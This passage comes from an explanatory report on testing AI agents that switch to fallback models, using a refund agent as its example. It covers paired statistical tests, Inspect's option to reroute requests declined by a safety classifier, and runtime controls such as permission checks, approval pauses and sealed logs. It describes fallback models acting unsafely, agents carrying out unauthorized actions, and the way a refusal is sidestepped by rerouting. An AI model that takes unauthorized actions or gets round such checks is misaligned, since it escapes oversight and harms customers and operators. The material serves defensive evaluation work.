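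The shop should repeat this test with the monitor's backup model. It should also shut down the monitor and the primary model together and confirm that the harness holds refunds until a check is possible.

### Comparing runs in pairs

A fallback model's unsafe rate is hard to interpret without the primary model's rate on the same histories. The shop therefore has both models continue each stored history from the handoff point, so differences between complaints affect them equally.

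*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models tested on separate sets of problems of that size would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. On the same problems, 8 points would be enough. Also averaging each model's results over many attempts at each problem would lower this to between 2 and 4 points. More attempts reduce the random variation in a model's answers, but they do not make up for having too few different complaints.

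The shop also needs to know how much A's own runs vary, so A should continue from each handoff point twice. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word does not remove this variation. With that setting, one of Gonuguntla's models departed from its own recorded run in more than 90% of controls, and the other did so in about half. Kang and colleagues count the effect of a model change as significant only if its confidence interval excludes zero and it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

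Suppose only B acts unsafely in 12 of 300 histories, only A does so in three, and they agree in the rest. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven among the 15 disagreements would happen about 3.5% of the time. So the shop has fairly good evidence that switching to B makes the agent less safe. With a split of six to three, the probability would be 51%, and the test would not show whether switching makes the agent less safe.

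*AgentAssay* (2026) compares an agent's performance before and after a change and gives one of three verdicts. The agent fails if it did significantly worse after the change and the difference is large enough to matter. It passes if the test found no significant difference and had enough runs to detect one that matters. Any other result is inconclusive. Without this third verdict, a small test that found no significant difference could look like a pass.

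A comparison needs many more runs to detect a small difference than a large one. With unpaired runs, a test needs about 330 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the unsafe rate from 1% to 4%, and about 1,800 for an increase from 1% to 2%. Three hundred runs with no unsafe behavior can show that a fallback model is reasonably safe, but a test of that size cannot reliably detect a doubling of a small risk.

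### Measuring two models under one name

Evaluation software can report results from two models as if they came from one. AISI's Inspect has an option that sends a request to a named fallback model when Anthropic's safety classifier declines it. Without this option, a declined request usually scores zero, the same as an ordinary failure. In a safety test, a declined request could instead look like a success because nothing harmful happened, even though the deployed agent would have continued on another model. With the option on, the score measures the primary model, the classifier and the fallback together.

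Inspect records which model the tester requested and which one answered each call, and it counts the fallback's answers in every run. The count includes later calls that went straight to the fallback without a new refusal, so the 18 steps after a handoff at step 12 would still be visible. Because the count also includes fallbacks by subagents and by models that score the run, a tester should check the individual calls before describing an agent's run as switched.

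Testers who want to measure the primary model alone can make Inspect report an error whenever the classifier declines a request. By default, the first such error stops the entire evaluation, so they also need the setting that lets the other runs continue.

Inspect's fallback works only with Anthropic's own API and cannot reproduce an outage, so the shop would have to force one separately. When the fallback answers, the API does not report which category of content triggered the filter. A tester could find out whether exploit code or a biology question caused a switch by running the same material with the fallback turned off.

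The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, published separate results for Fable 5 and its fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The filter mostly diverted science tasks, which may have been harder, so the gap between the first two rates does not measure the effect of switching. The three rates imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the evaluators said that Fable refused about 35%. Publishing the number of tasks in each group would make such discrepancies easier to resolve.

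Suppose the refund agent switched models in 60 of 1,000 test tasks. It acted unsafely in three of those 60 tasks and in two of the other 940. The combined rate is 0.5%, but the rate in tasks with a switch is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. A useful report would give these numbers, along with the model versions, what caused the switches and which model took each unsafe action. It should also include the number of tasks that ended in a refusal, and the result with those tasks counted as failures.

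### Limits while the agent is running

Testing cannot cover every switch, so operators also limit the agent in live use. Experiments support some of these limits. The others are sensible engineering practice, but nobody seems to have tested how they affect harm.

The most basic limit is to pin each model to a dated version, so that the tested model does not change under the same name. The main drawback is the extra work, because the operator has to repeat its tests whenever a provider retires a version. Until then, the operator also misses any safety improvements in newer versions. Outages and safety filters can still cause a switch away from the pinned model. The evidence that models differ makes pinning reasonable, but support for the practice itself comes from engineering judgment.

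An approved fallback list, like Sierra's, restricts switches to models that have passed the tests. The agent has to wait when no approved model is working, but even a short list makes this rare. If A is unavailable 1% of the time and B fails independently at the same rate, both are down only 0.01% of the time. A third model would save less than an hour of downtime a year and add several more switches to test. This calculation doesn't hold if A and B share a provider, because one outage could take down both. Side-by-side tests support keeping clearly unsafe models off the list, but no experiment has compared agents with and without such a list.

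Permissions enforced outside the model have the best experimental support. Xu tested several designs on 100 actions that the agent had no valid authority to take. The design without an authority check carried out all 100, and the designs that checked first carried out none. The simplest design with a check was as fast as the one without. The trials covered only six cases in a controlled system, but the check does not depend on which model proposes the action.

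*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that such checks are necessary because the text a model reads does not contain the user's true intent or the authority the user has granted. This overstates the case for simple rules, since the shop can write its $100 limit into the system prompt. The argument is more convincing for facts that text cannot establish, such as whether an email approving a refund really came from the manager. However, an outside check can enforce only rules that someone has written down, so it would not detect that the courier's message looks forged.

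Writing these rules takes more work as the number of tools grows. Protection against repeated actions also adds delay. Xu's full design ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and on Windows its median delay was about 0.09 seconds longer. That would hardly matter to a refund agent whose model calls take several seconds each. Reduced availability could matter more. The full design did not mark an action as finished without a stored record, and 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when Xu made the record-keeping fail.

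After a switch, an operator can also pause the agent before its next irreversible action. In the refund task, a person would approve the next refund or email that the fallback model proposes. If each call has a 0.5% chance of causing a lasting switch, about 14% of 30-call tasks include one. A shop that handles 1,000 such tasks a day might need 140 approvals, or nearly five hours of work at two minutes each. Customers would wait until morning if the model switched overnight.

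OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and Khraishi and colleagues recommend watching the first turns after a switch. Neither measured whether a pause prevents harm. Staff who see 139 correct refunds may approve the 140th without reading it, and an outsider who can trigger the safety filter could flood them with approval requests. Approving only the first action may not be enough, because a fallback model can make its first mistake several steps later. To reduce the workload, the shop could review only refunds above a certain amount and emails to new addresses, and keep doing so for the rest of the task.

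To apply the right threshold, the monitor needs a record of which model wrote each step. The record should also include the exact version, the reason for the switch and what the new model received. This takes little storage, since Xu's full design stored much more and used about 10 kilobytes per action. That design also sealed its records so that later changes would show. The seals revealed all 89 alterations that could be checked, while a version without seals revealed none. Sealing protects a record only after the harness has written it, and cannot correct a false model name from the provider. Keeping such records benefits safety indirectly, and the case for it rests mostly on engineering judgment.

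Notifying users of a switch is easy, but it can interrupt and confuse them, like the Cursor subscriber who mistook a deliberate switch for a bug. The cases of silent switching show that users take longer to find the cause of a problem when they don't know the model has changed, though not that a notice would have prevented harm. For the refund agent, notifying the shop's staff is probably more useful than notifying the customer, who can do little about the switch. Staff would know what to check from a notice such as "The agent changed models at step 12, and an $80 refund is waiting for your approval," but not from a label that only gives the new model's name.
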